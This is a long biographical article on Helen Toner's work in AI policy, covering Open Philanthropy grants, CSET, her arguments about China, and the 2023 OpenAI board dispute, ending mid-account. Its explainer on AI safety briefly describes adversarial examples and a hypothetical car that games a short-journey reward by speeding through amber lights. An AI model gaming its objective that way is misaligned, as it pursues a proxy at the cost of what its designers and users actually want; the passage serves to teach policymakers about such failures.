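# Helen Toner: career in AI policy, from charity research to the OpenAI board and the leadership of CSET

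## From Melbourne to grantmaking and Beijing, to 2018

Helen Toner is an Australian researcher in AI policy and the executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington that she helped found in 2019. Earlier she worked for GiveWell, which researches charities, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and studied Chinese AI in Beijing. She is best known for serving on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. She joined the board in 2021 and, as Fortune (2024) reported, resigned late in 2023 after helping to oust the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

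### Melbourne and effective altruism

Toner was born in Melbourne in 1992 and completed a bachelor's degree in chemical engineering at the University of Melbourne in 2014. Georgetown University's *Helen Toner*, a short staff biography, also lists a Diploma in Languages from the same university. *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) is a long interview with her for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. In it, she still put her knowledge of machine learning at an "advanced beginner" level, though she added that this was often more than most other people in the room had. As a student, she took part in United Nations Youth Australia, which runs mock diplomacy for young people, and planned a career in aid and development.

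The plan changed because of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. In its early years that often meant giving to charities that fight malaria and other diseases of poverty, but some members had begun to worry that people might one day build an AI system more capable than themselves and fail to control it. They thought hardly anyone was working on the problem.

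Toner did not take this seriously at first. In a 2017 talk at an effective altruism conference, quoted by the Australian news site Crikey in November 2023, she described how two organisers of the Melbourne group had persuaded her. She had initially thought them "philosophically confused" and "over-enthusiastic science fiction nerds" on AI. She soon came to agree with them, and in 2014 she was leading the group. Crikey does not quote any single argument that changed her mind, and she had some reason to exaggerate her early doubts because she was speaking to people who shared her views.

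In an October 2014 post, *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, Toner compared the movement with feminism and secularism. She wrote that each of those gives an answer to a question: should men and women be equal (yes), and what role should the church have in government (none). In her view, effective altruism is only the question of how to do the most good, and whatever its members currently recommend is a provisional answer that better evidence could overturn. She also did not want the movement to get stuck on one strategy. Newcomers in Melbourne were put off when members announced that the best way to improve the world was to earn as much as possible and give it to global health charities.

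If she was right about that, a student of aid and development who ends up in AI policy is still asking the same question but has reached a different answer. A later reply on the movement's own forum disagreed with her description, arguing that effective altruists do share an ideology because they favour particular methods and causes, whatever they profess about open questions. By December 2023, when a Wall Street Journal reporter interviewed her for an article reprinted by Kanebridge News as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, Toner had been distancing herself from the movement for some years. She told the reporter that both she and the community had changed since 2014.

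### GiveWell and Open Philanthropy

Toner worked briefly as an analyst at Vesparum Capital, a Melbourne investment firm, then joined GiveWell, an American nonprofit that researches charities and recommends those that do the most good per dollar. GiveWell publishes its reasoning so that donors can check it, and it favours programmes with a record of measurable results, such as distributing mosquito nets.

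Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell because Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna had billions of dollars to give away, far more than the best-documented charities could then absorb. GiveWell's staff began to look for whole causes that a very large donor might fund, including ones where nobody could yet measure results. Holden Karnofsky led this work. He had co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and co-founded Open Philanthropy in 2014, according to the podcast transcript on Podchaser. The two organisations were still linked in May 2017, when Karnofsky presented Open Philanthropy's work at a GiveWell research evening in New York (Open Philanthropy, 2017). They formally separated that year, and Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving.

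This history probably explains why some accounts of Toner's life wrongly place her AI policy research at GiveWell. Georgetown University's biography places it at Open Philanthropy, where she was a senior research analyst who "advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI policy and strategy". An older biography, the Federation of American Scientists' *Helen Toner*, has the same wording. Neither mentions GiveWell or gives dates for the post, so its exact dates are unclear. She finished her degree in 2014, was recommending grants for Open Philanthropy by May 2017, and had left for Beijing by about the spring of 2018.

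Open Philanthropy had its roots in charity work such as malaria nets and, much like Toner, came to AI later. Its staff chose causes by three tests: importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (whether money can help). In an essay for the foundation, Karnofsky wrote that he had come to think most of the causes that excited effective altruists, including the risks from advanced AI, did well on all three.

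*Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017), written when Dewey was the officer in charge, describes the programme's two halves. One covered misalignment risks, which concern whether AI systems will reliably do what people want. The other covered strategic risks, which concern how governments, companies and other powerful actors will behave as such systems arrive. Toner worked on the strategic half, where there was hardly any academic field to fund in 2017.

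Two grants she recommended that year illustrate what the job involved. In May, Open Philanthropy gave $1.5 million to the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), for a fellowship, research and meetings on the governance of advanced AI. Legal scholars knew a good deal about regulating dangerous technologies, but very few had worked on AI, and a fellowship pays young scholars to do so. Edward Parson and Richard Re, two professors at the school, ran the resulting project, AI Pulse. In 2019 they and two of its fellows published a paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*. Grants of this kind mostly produce people who go on working in the field, and it is hard to say how many would have done so anyway.

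The August grant was smaller and for a specific publication. Open Philanthropy gave $260,000 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, so that Richard Danzig could publish a manuscript on the risks of advanced technologies. Danzig had been Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, so defence officials who would have ignored a philosopher or a computer scientist were likely to read him. In 2018 the centre published his *Technology Roulette*, in which he argued that technological superiority is not the same as security. He warned that militaries that rush complex new systems into service will suffer accidents and unforeseen interactions, and that an accident in one country can harm all the others. Toner soon made a related argument about China.

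Open Philanthropy was also paying for safety work at OpenAI. In her 2017 talk, Toner mentioned a partnership meant to "shape their work on safety and governance". The connection mattered later, when Karnofsky gave up his seat on OpenAI's board and invited her to take it.

### The report on malicious use

In February 2017 Toner attended a two-day workshop in Oxford on how people might deliberately use AI to do harm. The report that followed a year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, had 26 authors from 14 institutions. They divided the threats into three domains: digital, such as automated hacking and tailored phishing messages; physical, such as drone attacks; and political, such as surveillance and fake video. They argued that in each domain AI could make existing attacks cheaper, make new ones possible and make attackers harder to identify. They asked policymakers to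 work closely with technical researchers, and researchers to consider misuse before publishing.

Toner is fourth of the report's 26 listed authors, after Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI. Other writers usually cite the report under Brundage and Avin's names. The organisers of a 2020 machine learning conference in Lausanne called Toner "a lead co-author" in their speaker biography, AMLD's *Helen Toner*. Given her prominent place in the list, "one of the leading co-authors" would be fair, but she did not lead the project.

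In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Toner said she thought the report had held up reasonably well. The participants had foreseen fake video but expected people to use it in politics, and the first deepfakes appeared in pornography before the report was published. She had a more serious reservation about the word "malicious". The group had wanted a document that everyone could support, with obvious villains, so the framing tended to leave out what governments do to their own citizens. By 2019 she had seen the Chinese state use AI as one part of its surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang, and she doubted that a new workshop could separate malicious uses from other uses so clearly.

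### Nine months in Beijing

Toner moved to Beijing in 2018 as a research affiliate of Oxford University's Centre for the Governance of AI. The Wall Street Journal's article dates the stay to 2019, which cannot be right. She was already director of strategy at CSET in April of that year, when Julia Galef interviewed her for *Misconceptions about China and artificial intelligence* (2019), an episode of Galef's podcast Rationally Speaking.

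She had studied Chinese on her own for two or three years beforehand, and in Beijing she studied it for 20 hours a week. By the end she could hold everyday conversations and follow the gist of professional talk at a conference, but she could not have given a lecture. She did her research informally, going to conferences, getting to know students and other foreigners who followed Chinese technology, and having perhaps five longer conversations with Chinese AI scientists.

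Those conversations surprised her. In her experience, Western researchers nearly always had some view of how AI would affect society. They might dismiss talk of catastrophe but worry about jobs. The Chinese professors told her that AI would be a good tool and that they had not really thought about risks. Toner told Galef that people in China might learn early that strong opinions about society are dangerous, that her sample might be odd, or that the professors might have seen no reason to confide in a foreigner with strange questions. Galef suggested that the Western debate might not have reached China. Five conversations are too few to show which explanation is right, and Toner did not claim otherwise.

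She could speak more reliably about what she saw herself. She came home with a much lower opinion of Baidu, which Western journalists often called "the Google of China" but which had little beyond its search engine to match Google's range of products. Two friends who studied machine learning at Tsinghua, one of China's best universities, took it for granted that American companies offered the best internships. People also talked remarkably little about an AI race and, at least in public, discussed AI as an economic opportunity.

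Toner thought Western coverage of China's "social credit" system, a set of schemes for rating the conduct of citizens and firms, was overblown because the schemes were still prototypes. She found the censorship of private messages and the camps in Xinjiang far more alarming. But she took them as signs that the Communist Party was preoccupied with control at home and might have less attention left for ambitions abroad. She admitted that the opposite view could also be right, and that tools built for control at home could later serve the state abroad.

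After nine months in Beijing, Toner told Wiblin that she felt "in no way qualified" to call herself an expert on China. But she agreed that even a little knowledge of the country was an advantage in Washington, since most people there had less.

### The case against the "arms race"

In November 2018 Toner, Remco Zwetsloot and Jeffrey Ding published "Beyond the AI Arms Race" in *Foreign Affairs*, the American journal of international relations. Zwetsloot and Ding also had ties to the Oxford centre. They wrote the essay in response to a book by Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, who had written that China was catching up with the United States and would soon equal it. The essay's subtitle referred to "the dangers of zero-sum thinking", meaning the assumption that whatever one country gains in AI the other must lose. Toner gave her own version of the argument in interviews in 2019.

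It starts with Toner's description of AI as a gradual improvement in software of every sort, which can't be counted by number and type as a country's nuclear weapons can. Even the term "autonomous weapon" has no clear boundary, since a land mine might count as one. She preferred to compare AI to electricity, which changed communications, transport and supply in every army and was never a weapon that one side got first. That makes it slightly odd to ask who will "get" AI first, and better to ask who will use it and for what.

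Next she disputed the evidence that China was ahead or soon would be. Commentators counted papers on deep learning, the dominant technique in AI, but some of the counts identified Chinese research by the authors' surnames and so credited China with work by Americans. Raw totals also ignored quality. Others argued that data is the new oil and that China, with its huge population and weak privacy rules, was the Saudi Arabia of data, a line Toner attributed to Lee. Toner replied that, unlike oil, a given set of data is mostly good for one purpose. Records of what shoppers buy help a company recommend products but do little for a system that interprets satellite images, an area where the United States had a massive lead.

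The last step in Toner's argument was that a government that wrongly believes it is in an arms race will try to stop the technology from spreading, by keeping out foreign students or restricting what researchers may publish. Toner thought this would fail, because AI researchers shared nearly everything openly, and would drive some of the best of them to other countries. She wanted Americans to think about their interests rather than their supremacy, and to plan for a world with a richer and stronger China.

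Toner conceded a good part of her critics' case. When Wiblin asked whether the Chinese government was making a huge push to lead the world in machine learning, she said it was, and in a more concerted and serious way than the American government. She granted that Beijing's economic language was weak evidence of its motives, and that the United States had a history of underestimating how fast China could develop new capabilities. Chinese technology companies also have ties to the armed forces, a subject she discussed with Elsa Kania, a colleague at CSET, in the Future of Life Institute's *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*. A critic might fairly answer that one determined rival is enough to make a race. Toner responded by treating AI as one part of a wider competition between the two countries, which she accepted was real.

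A deeper objection concerns the comparison with electricity, which works as long as AI is many separate tools, each trained on its own data for its own task. Wiblin asked what would follow if someone built systems that could reason generally and do almost any job. Toner answered that this was interesting to read about at weekends but was not something she considered in her day job. That was a reasonable way to divide her time in 2019. Since then, the leading companies have built their business on general-purpose models, and only a few firms, nearly all American or Chinese, can train the best ones. One can now ask whether a country can produce such a model, which is much closer to the question about nuclear weapons than Toner allowed. Her point about driving researchers away, which does not depend on the comparison, has held up better.

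## Helping to build CSET, 2019 to 2023

Georgetown University opened CSET in January 2019 because officials in Washington were asking more questions about AI than the city's think tanks could answer. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. There he had to judge which technologies the country should develop and which it should prepare to defend against. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he said he had usually made these decisions with less data and analysis than he wanted, often because time was short or no expert was available. He wanted CSET to give his former colleagues the data and analysis he had lacked.

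Matheny chose AI as the centre's only subject for its first two years. He worried more about how easily the systems of 2019 broke than about how powerful they were, since a computer science undergraduate could fool most of them.

CSET differs from an academic department mainly in its audience. Professors choose their own questions and write for other scholars, often over several years, while CSET takes many of its questions from policymakers and answers them in short reports and briefings. Matheny put its offices near the Capitol so that staff could easily meet lawmakers. He hired from the CIA, the Department of Homeland Security and technology companies as well as from universities, and his analysts worked with large datasets on publications, patents and jobs. The centre also trains people who then take jobs in government. According to CSET's *Funding Policy*, it does not lobby, although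 its authors may say which actions they think would improve security.

### One large funder

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* confirms press reports that the founding grant was $55 million over five years. It was the largest grant the foundation had made up to then. The foundation's reasoning drew on Danzig's *Technology Roulette*, the report that one of Toner's grants had supported. Open Philanthropy shared his worry about officials who pursue technological superiority single-mindedly, and hoped that good advice would make officials more careful.

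The foundation also worried that it might be too early for anyone to give useful advice on advanced AI, and that a new centre might draw attention that led to premature regulation. It said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left.

He left for the Biden White House in March 2021, but Open Philanthropy kept funding CSET. It had already added $8 million that January. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists a further $38.9 million over three years, which brings the three grants to about $102 million. CSET reported the August increase as $42 million, and neither side explains the small difference. By then Dewey Murdick, formerly the head of data science, was director, and the centre had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports.

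Critics worry that Open Philanthropy, and people who have worked for it or for the groups it funds, have too much influence over AI policy in Washington. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised a Politico investigation that found the foundation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would bind technology companies now.

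In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz complained that fellows the government borrowed from universities and nonprofits might serve their organisations' funders. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) extended this complaint to CSET. While at the White House, Matheny had used the law that allows such borrowing to hire Benjamin Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. Buchanan then helped design limits on exporting advanced chips to China. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had invested in the AI company Anthropic, which urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the limits.

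Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that Presidents Biden and Trump had both used the same law. The documents support him on one important point: the government reimbursed Georgetown every month for his salary, so no donor was paying for his time in the White House. Anthropic's letter came more than two years after the first chip limits, so it is poor evidence of why he wanted them.

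Still, a donor doesn't need to give orders if it funds people who already agree with it. Open Philanthropy wrote that Matheny "broadly shares our interest" in cost-effective ways of doing good, and it praised his team as likely to give "safety-conscious" advice. CSET counted among its successes the former staff who had gone to work at the National Security Council and in Congress. Toner did not move into government, but she did move from Open Philanthropy to the centre it had just funded. CSET has since found other donors with their own interests in AI policy, including Google's charitable arm, Microsoft and Nvidia. Open Philanthropy remains the only donor that CSET lists as giving more than $10 million.

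### Strategy, grants and a master's degree

Toner was on CSET's founding team as director of strategy. When she spoke to Wiblin and Harris in mid-2019, she had spent the previous six to nine months setting up the centre. That meant bringing together people who could study detailed questions about AI and national security, and deciding which questions to study first. She also wrote research and spoke for the centre in public.

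Between 2019 and 2021, while working at CSET, Toner took a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown. The programme is part of the School of Foreign Service, which also houses CSET, and Matheny had named it as one of the university's attractions. The degree filled a gap, because she had trained as a chemical engineer and learned about AI policy by making grants, while several of her new colleagues had spent whole careers in defence or intelligence.

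In March 2022 Toner became director of strategy and foundational research grants. The grants paid scientists outside CSET for technical research, whereas most of the centre's own analysts studied what governments should do about existing technology. CSET reports that one grant supported a study by the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory on how to measure the reliability of a machine learning system, and whether such measures predict how well it works in real use. Officials who buy AI for an army or a hospital need to know this, but policy analysts can't do the technical work to find out. The role partly returned Toner to grantmaking, which she had done at Open Philanthropy, probably the source of most of the money.

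### Explaining AI safety to officials

Much of her own writing was also about reliability. In a June 2020 piece for the Brookings Institution, she and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, warned that machine learning was "a risky choice" where the stakes are high. The next year she and Tim G. J. Rudner, another machine learning researcher, began "Key Concepts in AI Safety", a series of short papers that introduce policymakers to the technical field. CSET says AI safety researchers try to find out why machine learning systems behave in unintended ways and to build tools that make them reliable.

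Toner and Rudner sorted the problems into three groups. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when conditions change or someone tries to trick it. Assurance is people's ability to check what the system is doing, and it includes interpretability, the ability to tell why the system gave a particular answer. CSET's paper on specification defines it as conveying to the system exactly what its designers want.

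That paper mentions the online tests in which visitors must click on every picture containing a traffic light, and the same task can illustrate all three ideas. If a company trains a system to pass the test, specification is easy, because a picture either contains a traffic light or does not, so a programmer can mark each answer right or wrong. Robustness is harder, because the system may miss a light in fog, or fail because somebody has changed a few pixels in a way no human would notice. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example.

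Suppose the system has actually learned to spot road junctions instead of traffic lights. Most junctions in its training pictures have lights, so it scores well despite the error. The problem of interpretability is that someone would have to look inside the system, or test it on junctions without lights, to find out.

If the company then puts the system in a car and wants it to drive well, specification becomes difficult too, because there is no simple score for good driving. Designers who reward short journeys may get a car that meets that goal by speeding through amber lights.

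A fifth paper, in June 2024, dealt with uncertainty. A system that reports 90 per cent confidence should be right about nine times in ten, but many systems are not. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, by Toner and Ashwin Acharya, published by CSET in February 2022, used the centre's database of scientific papers to follow research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns its goal from human behaviour or feedback instead of a written formula.

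Most of the series predates ChatGPT, and some of its examples now look modest beside AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. The series' treatment of specification has probably aged best, because people now give AI systems instructions in ordinary language, which is rarely more precise than "drive well".

### The 2019 testimony on China

In June 2019 Toner testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress had set up around the time China joined the World Trade Organization to monitor the risks of closer ties. The commissioners sent questions in advance, and she told Wiblin that she prepared her written answers by going through her colleagues' draft reports and "cribbing all of their answers", so the new centre was already doing what Matheny had founded it to do.

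Her main message, which followed from her case against the "arms race," was that the United States can't lock AI inside its borders as if it were a device. Companies give away much of the software used to build AI systems. In the interview with Wiblin, she recommended replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" to see whether a sentence still makes sense, a test she thought came from the legal scholar Ryan Calo. A plan to keep advanced statistics out of China sounds absurd, but a plan to protect one particular military program does not. Toner expected these narrower controls to continue.

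She thought Americans would do better to attract talent. According to CSET's *Supporting U.S. Strategic Competitiveness in AI*, she told the commission that skilled people and data drive progress in AI, and recommended immigration reform and work on technical standards. Jeffrey Ding, who testified with her, said the United States was ahead in foundational AI while China had done comparatively well at applying AI in business.

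Several commissioners asked about China's repression of the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region. "The reason Xinjiang is happening is not AI," Toner answered, according to Air Force Times' *Will China leapfrog the US in AI* (2019). She said the Chinese government was willing to carry out the repression, and that any American response should condemn or sanction the whole policy, of which technology was a small part.

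That August she told the Future of Life Institute that some of the American alarm had been "a little bit farcical". Beijing seemed to have written its 2017 AI plan partly because the Obama administration had published one, and Americans then worried that China had a strategy and they did not.

### "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess"

By 2023 the argument had moved to large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT. In May Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that regulation might slow American companies enough for China or somebody else to make faster progress. In June Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that such fears were exaggerated. She wrote the article, "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", with Jenny Xiao and Ding. According to CSET's summary, they mainly argued that Chinese models lagged behind American ones and relied heavily on American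 research and technology.

As evidence, the three wrote that Chinese researchers they had spoken to put their country's models at least two or three years behind. WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model from 2021, had impressed journalists because it had ten times as many parameters (the numbers inside a model that determine its output) as OpenAI's GPT-3. But WuDao combined several models, which inflated the count. Baidu had launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with prerecorded demonstrations. Of the Chinese models whose chips the three could identify, 17 ran on chips from the American company Nvidia and only three on Chinese ones.

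They also expected politics to hold Chinese developers back. A chatbot's output is unpredictable, which is a problem in a country with strict censorship. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that his country's models could not count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Draft rules would have made developers responsible for the accuracy of their training data and their models' output. Toner and her co-authors concluded that the United States could safely regulate AI because China was not about to overtake it.

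This was sound as a description of mid-2023. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, agrees that China's best models were then far behind and that the gap looked likely to widen. Instead it narrowed, as Chinese companies began to release models that rivalled American ones in ability and beat them in efficiency. Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed investors so much that American technology stocks lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value. According to an essay in American Affairs, DeepSeek's technical advances were overstated, but American observers were at fault for believing that Chinese companies could only copy. Toner and her co-authors had not claimed that, and they allowed that China's position might yet improve. But their claim that China trailed by "years, not months" was out of date within two years.

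They were partly right about regulation. Under rules China adopted in 2023, a company must ask its model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects before release, and the model must answer at least 90 per cent of them "correctly". Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, found that some companies waited months for approval and others gave up on generative AI. The industry as a whole still caught up. He attributes this mainly to talented researchers and large technology companies with the engineers to build at scale, but also to regulators who issued narrow rules and revised them as they learned.

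This supports the article's policy conclusion but weakens one of the arguments for it. Toner, Xiao and Ding had cited China's heavy rules as a reason to expect slow progress there, which was in some tension with telling Americans not to fear rules of their own. They answered that careful regulation need not obstruct innovation. Sheehan's evidence suggests that even burdensome regulation matters less than money, talent and computing power, though it can't show how fast Chinese companies would have moved without the rules.

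The point about chips has held up better. American companies have far more capital and computing power, and Sheehan thinks this helped them regain part of their lead in the year to June 2026. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. Some Americans suspect Chinese companies of "distillation", or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If they are right, part of the dependence Toner described in 2023 remains.

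Toner's account of China had changed by the autumn of 2025. According to CSET's summary of an October television interview, the race was close, and Toner explained that China was concentrating on openly released models while the United States relied on the dominance of its big technology companies. In November she returned to the 80,000 Hours podcast, this time to discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. She said the American and Chinese governments were barely talking to each other about it.

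She also criticized the American limits on chip exports, which her former colleague Buchanan had helped design. She told Wiblin there had been "very little agreement" on their goal, because "China bad" was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on, so a measure that hurt China could win support without a clear purpose. DeepSeek is evidence that the limits failed if the goal was to keep China from building competitive models at all, but they may be working if the goal was to keep it some distance behind.

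## On the OpenAI board, 2021 to 2023

Toner joined OpenAI's board in September 2021 and kept her job at CSET. The board seat was part-time, but it carried more formal power than most company directorships because the board governed the charity that controlled the company.

### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2019 they had concluded they would need billions of dollars for computing power, so they created a business under the nonprofit and let investors buy into it. OpenAI (2019) limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit owned a management company that controlled the business. Microsoft, the largest investor, had only a minority economic interest.

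OpenAI's directors had to serve its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, whereas directors of an ordinary company look after its shareholders. Investors agreed in writing that the mission came first, even if they lost money. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. According to *Non-profit motives*, an Economist article from November 2023, a majority of directors could appoint or remove board members, and the board answered only to itself.

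When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. He left in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped to found Anthropic, a rival company started by former OpenAI staff. He invited Toner, who had worked under him at Open Philanthropy, to replace him. In the announcement, OpenAI (2021) quoted Altman praising her "emphasis on safety", and the chairman, Greg Brockman, said he valued her thinking about AI's long-term risks.

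The board shrank from eight members in March 2019 to six by the autumn of 2023, so four directors could dismiss the chief executive. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for the company. The independent directors were Toner; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Willison's *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding* summarises a New York Times report that the directors had argued for more than a year, partly over who should fill the empty seats.

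### What the board was not told

Toner first gave details of her complaints in May 2024, in an episode of The TED AI Show titled *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. Her best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she said the board learned about on Twitter.

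She repeated this under oath in a deposition that jurors watched on 6 May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), reporting from the courtroom, wrote that she remembered seeing screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Other reports of the deposition add that an employee's question to another director about the launch alerted Toner. Both accounts could be true, since the question could have led her to the screenshots, and in neither did Altman tell her.

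Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis has children with Musk, and his lawyers represented her at the trial, so she was hardly a neutral witness. But Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Toner left, did not claim that Altman had told the directors. They replied that ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model available for more than eight months. Toner had said much the same in a paper she co-wrote in 2023. This explains why nobody at OpenAI expected the launch to matter so much, but someone could easily have sent the directors a short message.

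Her other examples are more serious because the board's main job was to protect OpenAI's safety mission, and it could do little with wrong information about safety checks. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, its next big model. Toner later found that the committee had approved only one. Altman also didn't mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

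The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which had $175 million to invest in other companies. Toner said Altman had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. He said he did not benefit from the fund.

Toner conceded that Altman could offer an innocent explanation for each incident. That is partly why the board took so long to act, and also why outsiders find the case hard to judge. Her complaint was about the incidents taken together, and most of the evidence for it is in private messages and the memories of people who later fell out.

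### "Decoding Intentions"

In October 2023 CSET published "Decoding Intentions", by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner. The paper is about how governments can tell whether a promise about AI is sincere. Any company or country can promise to be careful, so the paper focuses on costly signals, which are statements or actions that will lose the sender money, reputation or political support if it does not follow through.

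"Decoding Intentions" describes four kinds of costly signal. A government can tie its own hands by making a public commitment that it would be embarrassed to break. It can sink costs at the start, for instance by building expensive AI testing facilities. Instalment costs fall due later, as when a country agrees to keep accounting for the AI chips in its data centres. Reducible costs come first, but the sender may recover them. For example, a company might invest in models whose workings people can understand, and customers might then prefer those models.

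Two of the paper's three case studies concern governments. The third, on companies that build large language models, caused the trouble. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published a "system card", a long document on the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. "Decoding Intentions" said that researchers had received the card well but that it had failed as a wider signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because ChatGPT had overshadowed it. Rivals had hurried to catch up, and Google had created a "green lane" to get products through review faster. The paper compared this with the race to the bottom that OpenAI said it wanted to avoid.

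*Decoding Intentions* judged Anthropic more favorably than OpenAI. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar, and the paper counted the lost revenue as a costly signal. It also said Anthropic's motive was to promote good norms in the industry. The paper was rather confident about that motive, given that a company may delay a product for several reasons.

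Altman objected to the criticism and to its timing. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, and he told Toner that the paper had put the company at risk. Futurism quotes an email in which he wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Sutskever agreed with Altman about the paper. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, he called its publication "not far from obviously inappropriate" and said that at one point he had supported removing Toner.

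A paper against careless racing was consistent with Toner's duty to OpenAI's mission. Still, Altman had a fair complaint that a director had praised a competitor in print during a federal investigation. Her former manager's marriage to one of Anthropic's founders made the paper's comparison of the two companies look worse. Dewey Murdick, CSET's director, told Axios (2023) that the paper was mainly about governments. He also pointed out that Altman often cited OpenAI's structure to reassure people, since the board could fire him. Murdick called that a costly signal too, and said, "We will find out whether that's relevant."

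According to the Wall Street Journal interview reprinted by Kanebridge News, Altman approached directors one by one to have Toner removed rather than putting his complaint to the full board. When the directors compared notes, they concluded that he had given one of them the false impression that another wanted her gone. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* cites a similar account in the New Yorker.

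Some reports treat the paper as the cause of the firing. Toner says the press has "way overplayed" it, because the directors were already seriously discussing Altman's dismissal by late October. The testimony about Sutskever supports her. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

### The memo and the vote

Sutskever began the process that led to Altman's dismissal by telling Toner about his concerns. He then spoke to all three independent directors, who asked him for screenshots, though the request may have come from D'Angelo alone. He sent them a 52-page memo in a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. He left out the rest of the board because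 he was discussing the matter only with the independent directors, and he kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would stop the discussions if he found out. A second memo criticised Brockman.

Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In the podcast, Toner said that two executives, presumably Sutskever and Murati, had told the board in October that they could not trust Altman. They used the phrase "psychological abuse" and saw no point in giving him feedback because he would not change. Toner added that they had since played down what they said.

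The memo's weakness is that Sutskever checked very little of it. He testified that he had believed what Murati told him and had not spoken to the other people the memo named as witnesses or participants. One section accused Altman of lying about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. Sutskever had heard about this only second-hand, and he later realised he did not know what Altman's position had been. He said the experience taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He did not recall the directors discussing whether to interview any of the witnesses.

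The independent directors had their own reasons for distrusting Altman, including the safety approvals and his attempt to remove Toner, so their case did not rest on the memo alone. But they could have tested their case further. Toner says they didn't because Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine the board if he had suspected anything, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. She may well be right, but the secrecy left them with no support ready among the staff or at Microsoft when they acted.

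Toner and three other directors, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley, voted to remove Altman in November 2023. Accounts differ on whether they voted on Thursday 16 or Friday 17 November. They may have settled the matter among themselves on the Thursday, but they dismissed him and announced it on the Friday, the date Fan and Nguyen also use in a Harvard law journal. Brockman lost the chairmanship, and Murati became interim chief executive.

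OpenAI (2023) said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. It mentioned a "deliberative review process" but gave no examples.

### Five days in November

To the directors' surprise, executives told them that OpenAI would collapse unless Altman returned, and a company lawyer suggested that letting it collapse would breach their legal duties. Toner answered that the company's destruction "would actually be consistent with the mission". Sutskever, who was at the meeting, remembered her saying this even more bluntly.

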